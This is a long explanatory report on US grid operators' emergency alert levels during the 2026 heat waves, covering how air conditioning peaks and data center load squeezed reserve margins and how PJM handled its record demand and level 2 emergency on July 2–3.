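# Grid operator emergency warnings during the US heat waves of July and August 2026

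## Who runs the US grid and what its emergency alerts mean

In July and August 2026, heat waves pushed electricity demand on several US power grids to record or near-record levels, and the organizations that run those grids issued emergency alerts. Air conditioning drove the peaks, and data centers, many of them built for artificial intelligence, added demand day and night. The alerts ranged from routine notices for power plant owners to a top-level emergency in the central United States. Texas met record demand without declaring an emergency.

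Almost all of these notices include the word "emergency" or "alert", so they are hard to compare. One may only postpone repairs at a power plant, while another with a similar name may come shortly before blackouts. To tell them apart, readers need to know a little about how a grid stays in balance and about the emergency scale that its operators share.

### What a grid operator does

A grid operator balances supply and demand on a regional grid minute by minute. It usually owns neither the power plants nor the lines. It forecasts demand, runs the market in which plants offer their output, tells each plant how much to produce and monitors the lines for overloads. Control room staff also plan for possible weather conditions and equipment failures, according to *PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (2026), published on PJM Inside Lines, the news site of the largest US grid operator.

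PJM runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and in Washington, D.C. Its territory includes the data centers of northern Virginia. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in 15 states of the Midwest and South and in the Canadian province of Manitoba. According to *Operationalizing Uncertainty* (Campbell, 2026), MISO serves 45 million people from about 2,000 generating units. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid in the central US and, since its expansion, in a separate western area. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid, NYISO runs the grid in New York State, and ISO New England runs the grid in the six New England states.

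Supply has to equal demand at every moment because a grid's wires store almost no energy. Large generators turn in step, at a speed that gives the current its 60 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the plants feed in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, which slow down and lower the frequency. Automatic controls correct a small dip within seconds. A larger dip triggers protective equipment that disconnects generators before the low frequency can damage them, and each disconnection deepens the shortage. If nothing stops this, it can cause an uncontrolled blackout across a whole region. Batteries help, but operators treat them as another source of supply, and they run out of charge.

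The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards and certifies the organizations that do this work. It distinguishes two roles, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright described in an emergency order to SPP (2026). A Balancing Authority plans resources ahead and keeps generation, load and exchanges with neighbors in balance within its area. A Reliability Coordinator has a wider view of the grid and the highest authority, including the power to act before an emergency develops. PJM, MISO and SPP each fill both roles on their main grids.

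### Load, outages and reserves

Operators measure demand, or load, in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Peak load is the highest demand in a given period, and in summer it usually occurs in the late afternoon.

The tightest hour often comes in the early evening, when solar output fades while air conditioners are still running. Net load, which is the demand that other plants, batteries and imports must meet after wind and solar, can then keep rising even after total demand has leveled off. MISO had this evening problem in mid-July 2026. Wind there averaged under 4 GW at times during the critical hours, and net load passed 109 GW on the tightest day, according to Energy GPS's *Heat Event Prompts Emergency Alerts* (2026).

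Supply can also shrink without warning. A forced outage is generating capacity that is unavailable because of an unplanned failure. Every operator expects some forced outages, but they become a problem when they rise well above the usual rate. On July 2, PJM had 18,100 MW of forced outages, compared with a seasonal rate of 12,800 MW, according to *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, which Hanson (2026) wrote for ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body. The difference of 5,300 MW is about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

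Operating reserve is generating capacity held ready to replace a plant or line that fails suddenly. Its speed matters as much as its size, so PJM separates reserve that can respond within ten minutes from reserve that needs up to 30. The most valuable kind, synchronized reserve, comes from generators already running in step with the grid and from customers who can cut their use within ten minutes.

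MISO sizes its contingency reserve by the most severe single failure that could hit its system. Its emergency procedure of 2022 gives a formula for what is left over, which works for any grid:

Reserve margin = available capacity − net exports − load − required reserve

Available capacity here excludes plants on outage and plants whose power cannot get past a congested line. Under that procedure (MISO, 2022), MISO issued a first advisory when it forecast a margin below 5 percent of load plus required reserve. The procedure called for a warning or an emergency declaration when the margin was below zero.

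A negative margin does not mean a blackout is close, because the formula counts only ordinary resources. Declaring an emergency gave MISO access to more than 9,000 MW that it could not use in normal conditions, according to MISO's *Operating Procedures* (2022). Much of an alert's practical effect comes from meeting the conditions in contracts and permits that otherwise keep these resources idle.

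One of these resources is demand response, programs that pay customers to cut their use of grid power when the operator calls. The cuts complicate demand records because they lower measured demand below what customers would otherwise have used. Operators therefore also calculate an unrestricted peak, which adds the cuts back.

### The three alert levels

NERC's Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) scale gives control rooms a common way to describe power shortages. Only a Reliability Coordinator can declare an EEA, on its own initiative or at the request of a Balancing Authority that is running short. A coordinator that learns of an emergency must notify its neighbors within 30 minutes, since they may be counting on imports from the affected grid.

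PJM gives NERC's definitions of the three alert levels in a guide for the public. At level 1, the operator has committed, or expects to commit, every available resource to meet load, firm sales and reserve requirements, and is concerned about sustaining its contingency reserve. At level 2, it can no longer meet its expected energy requirements but still maintains the minimum contingency reserve. It has put its emergency plan into effect but has not interrupted anyone's service. At level 3, it cannot meet the minimum reserve and has interrupted, or is about to interrupt, service to firm load, meaning ordinary customers who have not agreed to any cut.

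A level 3 alert thus does not by itself show whether the operator has begun disconnecting customers. It may have done so, or it may still be supplying everyone but be so short of reserve that the next failure could force it to disconnect some of them.

The standard lets a coordinator declare whatever level it needs without going through the levels in order, as SPP did when it went to level 3 on July 20. For the top level, however, the standard requires the operator to first have every plant running that can run in time and to have activated its demand response.

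### The operators' own labels

Each operator lays its own vocabulary over this scale. The table shows roughly how the terms line up.

| Shared scale | PJM | MISO, since June 2026 | SPP | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below level 1 | Hot Weather Alert, Capacity Advisory | Conservative Operations | Weather, Resource and Conservative Operations Advisories | None |
| Level 1 | Maximum Generation Alert | Maximum Generation Event Step 1 | EEA 1 | None |
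| Level 2 | Emergency demand response, voltage reduction | Step 2 | EEA 2 | Possible appeal to save power |
| Level 3 | Manual Load Dump Warning and Action | Step 3 | EEA 3 | Rotating outages possible or under way |

PJM uses four terms to show how urgent a notice is. It issues an advisory several days ahead and an alert a day or more ahead, and neither means that PJM needs emergency measures yet. It issues a warning in real time, when an emergency is imminent. An action is an instruction to do something now.

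PJM uses a Hot Weather Alert, the mildest of its summer notices, to get staff and equipment ready. It can issue one when temperatures approach 90 degrees Fahrenheit, or 93 in its southern zone, and at lower temperatures if the air is humid or gas plants may have trouble buying fuel. PJM added a newer notice, the Capacity Advisory, in June 2026 because it had begun to see shortages outside spells of extreme heat or cold, the American Public Power Association reported.

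A Maximum Generation Alert is less alarming than it sounds and, according to PJM Inside Lines, "does not require any action from customers". PJM issues it the day before it expects tight supply and declares level 1 at the same time. Owners of power plants and transmission lines then decide whether they can postpone maintenance or testing, and PJM warns neighboring grid operators that it may curtail exports to them. PJM also issues a Load Management Alert at the same time, as advance notice that it may call on demand response.

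When PJM makes that call, it draws on two groups of customers. PJM's *Estimated Demand Response Activity* (2026) defines emergency demand response as the part supplied by customers who run their own generators under permits that require a level 2 alert, and pre-emergency demand response as the rest of the program. PJM can use the pre-emergency group without issuing a level 2 alert. Participants get 30, 60 or 120 minutes' notice depending on how fast they can react, so PJM has to notify the slowest two hours before it needs them, based on a forecast.

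Past that point, PJM can direct data centers and other large users onto their backup generators, but only with an emergency order from the US Energy Department under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act (a "202(c) order"). It can also have utilities lower the voltage on local lines by 5 percent, which saves an estimated 1,700 to 2,000 MW and which most people never notice. PJM issues a Manual Load Dump Warning when rotating outages may follow, and a Manual Load Dump Action to order them.

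PJM issues a separate set of notices about overloaded lines rather than regional power shortages. These include the Post-Contingency Local Load Relief Warning, the most common of all PJM's emergency procedures. PJM uses it to notify a line owner that the local network is under stress, and power loss rarely follows. A Load Shed Directive does cut off customers, but only in a limited area to protect local equipment, and this can happen even when the region as a whole has spare power.

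MISO renumbered its emergency steps shortly before the summer, so "Step 3" in a news report from 2025 and "Step 3" in one from July 2026 are different events. Under the old system, a Maximum Generation Event had five steps. Step 1 matched level 1, Steps 2 to 4 belonged to level 2, and Step 5 meant rotating outages. From June 1, 2026, MISO reduced the five steps to three and dropped the alert that used to precede them, according to Hoosier Energy (2026), an Indiana power cooperative. At each step, MISO may now use some or all of the measures listed for it. A MISO notice that a Nebraska utility group passed on in July, NMPP Energy's *[MISO] Updated* (2026), pairs Step 1 with level 1, and the higher steps appear to match the higher levels of the shared scale.

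SPP follows the standard most closely. SPP's *Current Grid Conditions* (2026) lists three advisories that come before the alert levels: one for extreme weather, one for tight or uncertain supply, and one for conditions that call for cautious operation of the whole system. SPP counts the first two, Weather and Resource Advisories, as normal operations, and it doesn't ask the public to do anything under any of the three. SPP calls the alert levels EEA 1, 2 and 3 and doesn't give them names of its own.

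Appeals to the public to save power are voluntary and generally begin at level 2. PJM attaches its appeal to a Voltage Reduction Alert and aims to publish it 12 to 15 hours before the hours it covers. MISO now treats an appeal as a separate decision, because its instructions during a winter storm in January 2026 confused utilities, and only some asked their customers to save power. Local utilities usually pass the message on. The city of Columbia, Missouri, asked residents to use less power during a level 2 alert from 4 to 8 p.m. on July 15, according to *Columbia urges residents to use less power after ‘Energy Emergency Alert’ issued* (Shiner, 2026).

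Most headlines about a grid "emergency" concern these lower levels, at which nobody loses power. For July 2026, PJM (2026) logged six level 1 alerts, four pre-emergency demand response actions and two emergency ones. A newspaper could fairly call all twelve emergency measures, but PJM got through both of the month's heat waves without customer blackouts, as Hanson noted.

### From level 1 to level 3 in one day

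A hypothetical grid shows how the alert levels follow from arithmetic. It has 50,000 MW of power plants and must hold 2,000 MW in reserve. On a hot day, 4,000 MW of the plants' capacity is out of service, leaving 46,000 MW.

| Time | Available supply (MW) | Demand after cuts (MW) | Spare (MW) | Alert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | 46,000 | 42,000 | 4,000 | None |
| 2:00 p.m. | 46,000 | 44,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
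| 4:00 p.m. | 45,000 | 43,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 7:00 p.m. | 44,500 | 43,500 | 1,000 | 3 |
| 7:20 p.m. | 43,000 | 43,500 | −500 | 3, with outages |

In the morning the grid has 2,000 MW more than it needs for load and reserve together, a margin of 4.5 percent, which is low enough for an advisory under MISO's 2022 rule. By 2 p.m. demand has used up the margin. Every plant is either running or held in reserve, and the operator declares level 1.

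Then a 1,000 MW plant fails while demand climbs to 44,500 MW, and spare capacity drops to 500 MW. The operator goes to level 2 and calls on 1,500 MW of demand response. Once those customers cut their use, the reserve is fully restored. Factories may have been paid to slow down, but no household has lost power.

Solar output falls by 1,000 MW at sunset, and a neighboring grid can sell only 500 MW. Demand would now be 45,500 MW, but demand response and a 500 MW voltage reduction hold it to 43,500 MW, which leaves half the required reserve. This is level 3, although no customers have lost power. Twenty minutes later, a 1,500 MW plant fails, and demand exceeds supply by 500 MW.

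The operator orders rotating outages only at this point. These are controlled blackouts meant to prevent an uncontrolled collapse. The operator tells local utilities how many megawatts to shed, and the utilities choose which neighborhoods to disconnect. After a while, they restore power to those neighborhoods and disconnect others. The 500 MW here is a little over 1 percent of demand, but the operator would probably order more to rebuild some reserve in case another plant fails.

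## How air conditioning peaks combine with data center load

Air conditioning makes electricity demand rise and fall with the weather, while data centers add a nearly constant load. In a heat wave, the grid has to supply both while the heat reduces what power plants and lines can deliver.

### Why demand follows the weather

Air conditioners use more electricity on hot days because more heat enters the building and each unit of heat takes more electricity to release into the hotter air outside. Humidity adds to the load because air conditioners also condense water out of the air. PJM therefore tracks a temperature-humidity index (THI). Its daily maximum averaged 76 in the summers of 2015 to 2025 and was 85 on July 2, 2026.

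*June Hot Weather Operations* (Dajewski, 2026) lists PJM's peak load for each day as that heat wave built up. On Monday, June 29, the average high temperature across PJM, weighted by demand, was 88°F, and load peaked at 144.2 GW. On Tuesday the figures were 90°F and 149.7 GW, and on Wednesday 95°F and 161.6 GW. Peak load grew by 17.4 GW in two days, or about 2.5 GW per degree. Part of the increase came from higher humidity and from buildings that had been absorbing heat since Monday. Little of it can have come from new data centers, which take years to build.

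The daily peak comes several hours after the sun is highest. Walls and roofs warm up slowly, and in the late afternoon people come home and turn on air conditioners and stoves while many shops and offices are still open. PJM's load on July 2 peaked at 5:55 p.m.

In May 2026, the US Energy Information Administration projected about 1,610 cooling degree days for the year, 4 percent more than in 2025, according to POWER's *From Tail Risk to Design Baseline* (2026). This standard measure of the need for air conditioning adds up how far each day's average temperature exceeds 65°F, so a day that averages 80°F counts as 15.

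### What a flat load takes from the margin

Modo Energy, an energy analytics firm, treats data centers as a constant load. Such a load raises demand by a larger percentage at night and in mild seasons than at the summer peak. For example, data centers drawing a steady 5 GW would make up 5 percent of demand on a morning when the grid carries 100 GW, but about 3 percent at PJM's measured peak of 162.7 GW on July 2.

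The lower percentage is misleading because the margin shrinks much faster than the share does. Suppose a grid has 170 GW of supply available after outages and must hold 5 GW in reserve. By evening, solar output falls by 5 GW, but other demand falls by only 3 GW.

| Time | Available supply (GW) | Demand with data centers (GW) | Data centers' share | Margin without data centers (GW) | Margin with them (GW) |
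|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 170 | 100 | 5.0% | 70 | 65 |
| Late afternoon | 170 | 162.7 | 3.1% | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Evening | 165 | 159.7 | 3.1% | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The data centers reduce the margin by 5 GW in every row, which is 7 percent of the margin in the morning, more than two thirds in the late afternoon and nearly all of it in the evening.

PJM had the same evening problem on July 2. When load peaked, wind and solar were supplying about 13.7 GW, which left a net load of 149.0 GW. Net load then rose to 153.5 GW. Air conditioners use less power as the evening cools, but data centers use about the same amount.

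New power plants help only if they can run in such hours. PJM rates each type of plant by the share of its capacity that counts toward reliability. Charles River Associates' *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast* (2026), a draft the consultancy presented to PJM's members in August, lists the 2026 ratings as 95 percent for nuclear, 70 percent for gas, 52 percent for four-hour batteries and 9 percent for solar. At those ratings, covering a steady 5 GW would take about 5.3 GW of nuclear, 7.1 GW of gas, 9.6 GW of four-hour batteries or 56 GW of solar.

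These ratings cover the whole year, including dark winter mornings, so they understate what solar contributes on a July afternoon. Solar can also help after sunset when combined with batteries. California had rolling blackouts in the summer heat of 2020 and has since added a lot of both. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, calls the state "basically in a good situation" in Axios' *The grid's extreme heat problem is changing* (2026). Texas also relied on solar and batteries in July.

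Taking 5 GW of data center load off the grid would restore the margin, but so would weather two degrees cooler, since PJM's demand rises 2.5 GW per degree. A normal number of plant failures would also be enough, since PJM's forced outages on July 2 were 5.3 GW above the seasonal rate. A shortage therefore can't be attributed to data centers alone. Of the three factors, only data center load is predictable, because a large data center has to arrange its connection well in advance and will draw power on every hot day.

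### How steady data centers are

Data centers also need cooling, so their load rises somewhat with the temperature. BTW Media's *US heatwave strains grids as AI data centres add peak power demand* makes this point but gives no figure for the increase. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data center's total electricity use to that of its computers, gives a rough limit on the increase. Anything above a PUE of 1 is overhead, which is mostly cooling but also includes items such as lighting and losses in electrical equipment.

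Charles River Associates assume a PUE of 1.32 for data centers that don't run AI and 1.1 for those that do, so overhead is about 24 percent of the total load at non-AI sites and 9 percent at AI sites. For a group of data centers with a total load of 5 GW, the overhead would be 1.2 GW if none of them run AI and under 0.5 GW if all of them do. Even if all the overhead were cooling and a heat wave raised it by half, the group's load would grow by only 0.2 to 0.6 GW, compared with the 17.4 GW that weather added to PJM's demand in two days.

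The two ratios are planning assumptions rather than measurements from a hot afternoon, and an older site with inefficient chillers could perform worse. Still, they suggest that data centers strain the grid in a heat wave mainly because they are large, with the extra cooling they need adding only a little to their load.

Data center load also varies because people use AI services more at some hours than at others. The consultants assume that peak hours account for 75 percent of that use. Training a new model doesn't depend on when customers are awake. As more computing goes into answering requests rather than training, data center load could follow the working day more closely, and more of it would then fall in the hours when air conditioning use is also high.

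AI load can fluctuate sharply over seconds and minutes. In a training run, thousands of chips may calculate together and then pause together to exchange data, which makes their power use jump up and down. Malik reported that these swings are damaging the industry's own facilities (*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Bloomberg, August 6, 2026).

Grid operators worry more about data centers that drop off the grid all at once. A sudden loss of load leaves too much generation running and pushes the frequency up. In May 2026, NERC ordered action after data centers had unexpectedly cut their load or made it swing rapidly, according to Utility Dive's *Data center interconnection delays complicate demand forecasting*. NERC did this through a "Level 3 alert", which belongs to a scale for industry notices that is separate from the energy emergency levels.

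It is therefore fair to call data center load "flat" when assessing whether a region has enough capacity at 6 p.m., but not when engineers are working to keep the grid's frequency steady.

### What heat does to the grid itself

Heat also cuts supply. Gas turbines produce less power because hot air is thinner, so the compressor takes in less of it with each turn. Steam plants also produce less because the water or air that condenses their steam is warmer. Hot power lines lose more energy, and they expand and sag, so operators may have to limit the flow to keep them clear of trees and the ground.

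Michael Webber of the University of Texas at Austin told Axios that air conditioners, transmission lines and power plants all become less efficient just when people need them most, which he called a "triple whammy." The equipment also becomes more fragile, and operators run it harder.

PJM's outages rose with the temperature, from 14,856 MW of capacity at the July 1 peak to 18,363 MW at the July 2 peak, according to preliminary figures from Dajewski. Demand before customer cuts also rose by 6.7 GW, so the grid lost about 10 GW of margin in a day. PJM lists equipment trouble and environmental limits as causes of outages, along with heat, which it records as "ambient air."

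Hot nights make the damage worse. Transformers, which step voltage up or down, give off heat as they work, and their insulation ages faster at high temperatures. They normally recover overnight. During PJM's heat wave, the low on the warmest night was 83°F in Philadelphia and 80°F in Chicago. Webber similarly considers a Texas night that cools only to 78°F a bigger problem than a 105°F day.

Gramlich sees the greatest risk in the local networks that deliver power to homes, and thinks utilities may need to keep more spare transformers. The German broadcaster DW reported that a transformer in France broke down in the heat in late June, and nearly 70,000 households lost power, some of them in Brittany for about 24 hours. A region can thus have local blackouts even when it has plenty of generation, and no Energy Emergency Alert would warn of them.

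Data centers contribute less to this local problem. A large one usually connects to high-voltage lines through its own substation, so it doesn't load the transformer on a residential street. But its steady demand keeps the high-voltage lines and large transformers more heavily loaded at night.

The same demand also affects the mild months, when plant owners shut units down for repairs. These periods are shifting as the climate warms. In Texas, the mild stretch of spring moved 2.4 days earlier per decade between 1959 and 2022, and the mild stretch of fall moved 1.1 days later per decade, according to a 2024 study that Webber co-authored. Air conditioning season now takes up more of the year, and data centers raise demand in the remaining months. Owners who postpone repairs because they can't find a week of low demand may enter the next summer with plants that are more likely to fail.

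### Comparing days of similar weather

Comparing hot days from different years is one way to look for the effect of data centers on electricity demand. If demand rose from one year to another in the same weather, something else must have changed. PJM's table of past peaks, which Dajewski presented to its operating committee, allows a rough comparison.

| Day | Average high (°F) | THI | Peak load (GW) |
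|---|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2012 | 96 | 83 | 154.3 |
| July 18, 2013 | 93 | 83 | 157.5 |
| July 25, 2016 | 93 | 83 | 150.2 |
| July 19, 2019 | 93 | 84 | 151.6 |
| July 16, 2024 | 93 | 83 | 152.6 |
| June 23, 2025 | 95 | 84 | 160.2 |
| July 1, 2026 | 95 | 84 | 161.6 |
| July 3, 2026 | 95 | 84 | 159.4 |

July 1, 2026, was one degree cooler than July 17, 2012, but its peak load was 7.3 GW higher. Its peak was also 1.4 GW higher than that of June 23, 2025, which had the same temperature and humidity index. Both increases are consistent with data centers adding load to the grid.

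Other rows in the table show that such a comparison can prove little. The days in 2013 and 2016 had the same temperature and index, but the 2016 peak was 7.3 GW lower, a difference the same size as the increase between 2012 and 2026. July 3, 2026, matched June 23, 2025, but its peak was 0.8 GW lower, which by the same reasoning would imply that demand fell over the year.

Dajewski named the Independence Day holiday as a reason for low loads on July 3, a Friday that many people had off. He also raised the possibility of saturation, when air conditioners are already running nonstop and more heat cannot make them draw more power. Temperatures within PJM differed between July 1 and July 3, although the average was 95°F on both days. Chicago cooled from 95°F to 86°F, while Washington warmed from 96°F to 102°F.

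Long-term changes make it even harder to isolate the effect of data centers. Rooftop solar lowers the demand that PJM measures, because a house with panels buys less from the grid in the afternoon. Efficient lighting and newer air conditioners also reduce demand, and a factory closing can remove a large load. Population growth, new factories and electric cars increase demand. Data centers may therefore have added less than 7.3 GW since 2012, or they may have added more while other demand fell. The second possibility is plausible because the 2024 peak was 4.9 GW below that of 2013 in the same weather, even though data centers had been spreading in northern Virginia for years.

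PJM had expected summer demand to reach 156 GW, with 169 GW as an unlikely but plausible extreme. By July 1 it was projecting 166 GW for the next day, and its spokesman Daniel Lockwood attributed the high estimates to the heat, according to *Data center boom collides with record heat, testing power grid* (Wittenberg and Storrow, 2026). Only weather could have raised the forecast for the July peak by 10 GW in a few weeks.

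PJM explained the longer trend differently. In its summer outlook, quoted by WDAD (2026), a Pennsylvania radio station, senior vice president Michael Bryson said data centers were driving up load faster than new generation was arriving. Both explanations can be true, since heat made July 2 a record day and data centers had left PJM a smaller margin for meeting that demand.

### Data centers' share of demand

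Data centers use about 4 percent of US electricity, and the Energy Department projects that their share could reach 9 percent by 2030, according to BTW Media. They are unevenly spread, with 35 percent of North American data center capacity, including sites under construction, in PJM, according to Charles River Associates.

These figures allow a rough estimate for PJM, which delivers about a fifth of the country's electricity. If PJM's share of national data center electricity use matches its 35 percent share of capacity, data centers account for around 7 percent of its yearly consumption. Their share of the summer peak would be smaller, because other demand is then far above its average. The estimate could easily be off by a few percentage points, because the capacity figure includes unfinished buildings and the national figure comes from a trade site.

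The share varies widely across PJM. Modo Energy expects annual demand to grow 173 percent by 2046 in the zone of Dominion, the utility that serves most of northern Virginia's data centers. A region-wide reserve margin is of limited use to such an area if the transmission lines into it are full. During the July heat wave, PJM reached limits on power flows into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas.

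There is less evidence for the other two grids. The consultants put 54 percent of capacity in PJM, MISO, SPP, Texas and the Southeast combined, which leaves 19 percent for the four besides PJM. Storrow (2026), in *Extreme heat offers sneak peak of grid’s data center challenges*, called data centers a small but growing part of demand in SPP. Yet SPP was the grid that declared a level 3 emergency in July, so the severity of the summer's alerts did not follow the concentration of data centers.

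Data centers' forecast growth is much larger than their present use. PJM projected that they would add up to about 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030. Spread evenly, that is about 6 GW a year, so the two-day rise in demand at the start of July equaled almost three years of data center growth. The data center load, however, remains after a heat wave ends.

In January 2026, PJM trimmed its demand forecast after looking more closely at which projects were likely to need power. It still expected the summer peak to grow by 3.6 percent a year for ten years, compared with 0.3 percent in its 2021 forecast (Behr, 2026, *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*). Starting from 156 GW, the peak would reach about 222 GW after a decade at the higher rate and 161 GW at the lower one. Modo Energy attributes 78 percent of the growth in PJM's peak to 2046 to large loads.

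The expected growth already affects prices. PJM holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data center growth raised total revenue from the last four auctions by $29.4 billion (Utility Dive, 2026). Part of that increase reflects data centers that don't exist yet, so it doesn't measure load in July 2026. It does show how expensive additional demand becomes when spare capacity is scarce.

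### What NERC expected of the summer

NERC's 2026 Summer Reliability Assessment, published in May, gave a better outlook than the year before. It found that every area had adequate resources for normal summer conditions. Three areas, including the Northwest, faced an elevated risk of shortage in more extreme weather, according to WECC (2026), the reliability body for the western grid. New England was also one of the three, and NERC expected it to have fewer guaranteed imports, according to FERC (2026), the federal energy regulator.

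NERC lowered its rating for MISO, SPP and ERCOT from elevated to normal risk, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Solar Energy and Storage Reduces Risk of Outages* (2026). New supply was the main reason. The American Public Power Association reported that summer capacity had grown by more than 58 GW across the areas NERC assesses, more than three times the previous year's increase. Much of the new capacity was solar and batteries, so the total overstates how much is available on a hot evening, when solar output is fading and batteries have only a few hours of charge.

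Slower data center growth also improved the outlook, according to *Data center slowdown eases risks to summer grid* (Marshall, 2026). Several areas had cut their forecasts because large customers were connecting later than they had requested. Even so, NERC's forecast of total peak demand was more than 11 GW higher than in 2025, according to *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print*, a summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner.

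NERC expected net demand in Texas to be 4.5 percent lower than it had projected for the previous summer. Utility Dive reported that this was partly because NERC counted on more demand response from large computing sites. In PJM, NERC expected data centers to keep growing, but more slowly. PJM's unrestricted peak on July 2 was 168.2 GW, about 12 GW above PJM's main forecast. The expected slowdown in data center growth makes heat an even likelier explanation for the gap.

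The assessment also covered some of the dangers that later mattered. NERC warned about long spells of low wind, like the one MISO had during its mid-July emergency, and about large loads that disconnect without notice. It considered PJM's reserves sufficient for intense heat waves, and PJM did avoid blackouts in July, though only with emergency measures.

NERC's risk ratings were a poor guide to where emergencies would occur. Of the three grids it had moved to normal risk, MISO and SPP declared emergencies in July, and ERCOT did not.

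## PJM's record demand and second-level emergency, July 1–5

On Thursday, July 2, 2026, PJM probably had the highest demand in its history. It declared a level 2 emergency that afternoon and another on Friday. It used almost every measure short of moving data centers to backup generators, lowering the voltage or cutting off customers. PJM avoided blackouts, but how close it came to a shortage is disputed.

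### The forecast and the first alerts

In May, PJM forecast a milder summer, with demand peaking at about 156,400 MW, against 180,200 MW of generating capacity and 7,800 MW of demand response, according to PA Environment Daily (2026), a Pennsylvania news site. PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) projected adequate reserves under normal conditions, with demand response and emergency procedures planned for less likely ones, such as extreme heat or many plant failures. Demand on July 2 came within 1 GW of PJM's severe case, which PJM had given a one-in-ten chance, so it had planned to use emergency measures on such a day.

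PJM began preparing on June 25, when it issued a Hot Weather Alert and recalled power plants from maintenance. Owners had until the start of June 29 to finish repairs, after which PJM would count any continuing outage as forced. The alert covered the western zone on June 29 and the whole region from June 30.

The American Public Power Association published PJM's peak load forecasts as of early June 26. For the first two days, the forecasts were close to the peaks that Dajewski later presented, but they were too low for the next two.

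| Day | Forecast on June 26 (GW) | Peak load (GW) | Difference (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 29 | 141.8 | 144.2 | +2.4 |
| June 30 | 150.2 | 149.7 | −0.5 |
| July 1 | 157.8 | 161.6 | +3.8 |
| July 2 | 160.9 | 168.2 | +7.3 |

The July 2 peak in the table includes the demand that customers were paid to cut.

PJM soon raised its forecast, telling the Energy Department on Saturday, June 27, that July 2 might bring a new all-time peak, News From The States reported. In the same filing, it asked for authority to move large users onto backup generators. The department granted that authority, along with relief from emission limits for power plants. By Thursday morning, PJM expected the day's load to break its 2006 record, according to *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* (DiGangi, 2026). Dajewski counts the forecast among the week's successes.

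PJM declared level 1 for each day from Wednesday, July 1, to Friday, July 3, always a day ahead. It issued the Maximum Generation Alert for Wednesday at 11:12 a.m. on Tuesday, and those for Thursday and Friday shortly after 4 p.m. the day before. PJM needed nothing stronger on Wednesday, although load was about as high as the previous summer's peak.

### Thursday evening

PJM began calling on demand response at 11:30 a.m. on Thursday, starting with the customers who need two hours' notice. By 4:45 p.m. it had called the entire pre-emergency group. During the heat wave, PJM said it had sufficient resources "if the generation fleet and transmission system perform as expected", in a statement quoted by The Daily Signal's *Operator Warns of Record Power Demand as Heat Continues*.

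Some generators tripped offline around 5 p.m., as load neared its peak, and PJM took five further steps within 47 minutes. The times below come from PJM's operations log for July.

| Step on July 2 | Area | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy Load Voltage Schedule Action | Whole region | 4:49 p.m. | 8:50 p.m. |
| Emergency demand response, level 2 | Whole region | 5:00 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
| Maximum Generation Emergency Action | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:18 p.m. | 8:40 p.m. |
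| Warning about use of backup generators | Mid-Atlantic and Dominion | 5:32 p.m. | 8:20 p.m. |
| Deploy All Resources Action | Baltimore, Washington and Dominion | 5:36 p.m. | 8:30 p.m. |

The voltage action supports voltage on the high-voltage network so that the network can carry more power. It differs from a voltage reduction. Under the Maximum Generation Emergency Action, plants can exceed their normal maximum output, up to a higher emergency limit.

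The Deploy All Resources Action was the most drastic of the five, but it covered only three utility areas: Baltimore Gas and Electric, Pepco in and around Washington, and Dominion. PJM told every running plant there to raise its output to its emergency maximum and every idle one to start as soon as possible. Demand response customers had to cut their use as soon as they were called. PJM also asked utilities to consider a public appeal to save power.

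Measured load peaked at 5:55 p.m., nineteen minutes after that order. PJM again took local measures at Friday's peak, but they were milder. It issued a Local Maximum Generation Emergency Action, which lasted from 5:03 to 7:50 p.m., for the same three areas and a backup generator warning for Dominion alone.

### When PJM called demand response

*Hot Weather Operations and Load Management Events, July 2-3* (Baker, 2026) lists the calls and releases on both days. It is a presentation to the PJM subcommittee that deals with such programs.

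| Day and group | Notice needed | Called | Cuts due | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2, pre-emergency | 120 minutes | 11:30 a.m. | 1:30 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
| July 2, pre-emergency | 60 minutes | 12:30 p.m. | 1:30 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
| July 2, pre-emergency, east | 30 minutes | 3:45 p.m. | 4:15 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
| July 2, pre-emergency, west | 30 minutes | 4:45 p.m. | 5:15 p.m. | 9:30 p.m. |
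| July 2, emergency | 30, 60 or 120 minutes | 5:00 p.m. | 5:30, 6:00 or 7:00 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
| July 3, pre-emergency | 60 or 120 minutes | 11:00 a.m. | 12:00 or 1:00 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
| July 3, pre-emergency | 30 minutes | 1:00 p.m. | 1:30 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
| July 3, emergency | 30, 60 or 120 minutes | 2:00 p.m. | 2:30, 3:00 or 4:00 p.m. | 8:45 p.m. |

On Thursday, PJM called the emergency group less than an hour before the peak. Only the customers who can react within 30 minutes had to act before 5:55 p.m., and the slowest had until 7 p.m. Friday's peak was 159.4 GW, almost 9 GW below Thursday's, but PJM called the group three hours earlier, so all of its customers had to act by 4 p.m. The American Public Power Association reported that PJM wanted to build up reserves for the evening, so a level 2 declaration on a day of lower demand can reflect caution.

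### Whether July 2 set a record

PJM has published two peaks for July 2, one below its previous record and one above it.

| Figure | MW | Compared with 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured peak, July 2, 2026 | 162,713 | −2,850 |
| Record of August 2, 2006 | 165,563 | – |
| Unrestricted peak, July 2, 2026 | 168,158 | +2,595 |

The measured peak is the power the grid delivered at 5:55 p.m. The unrestricted peak is an estimate for the hour from 5 to 6 p.m. that adds back the load cut by demand response.

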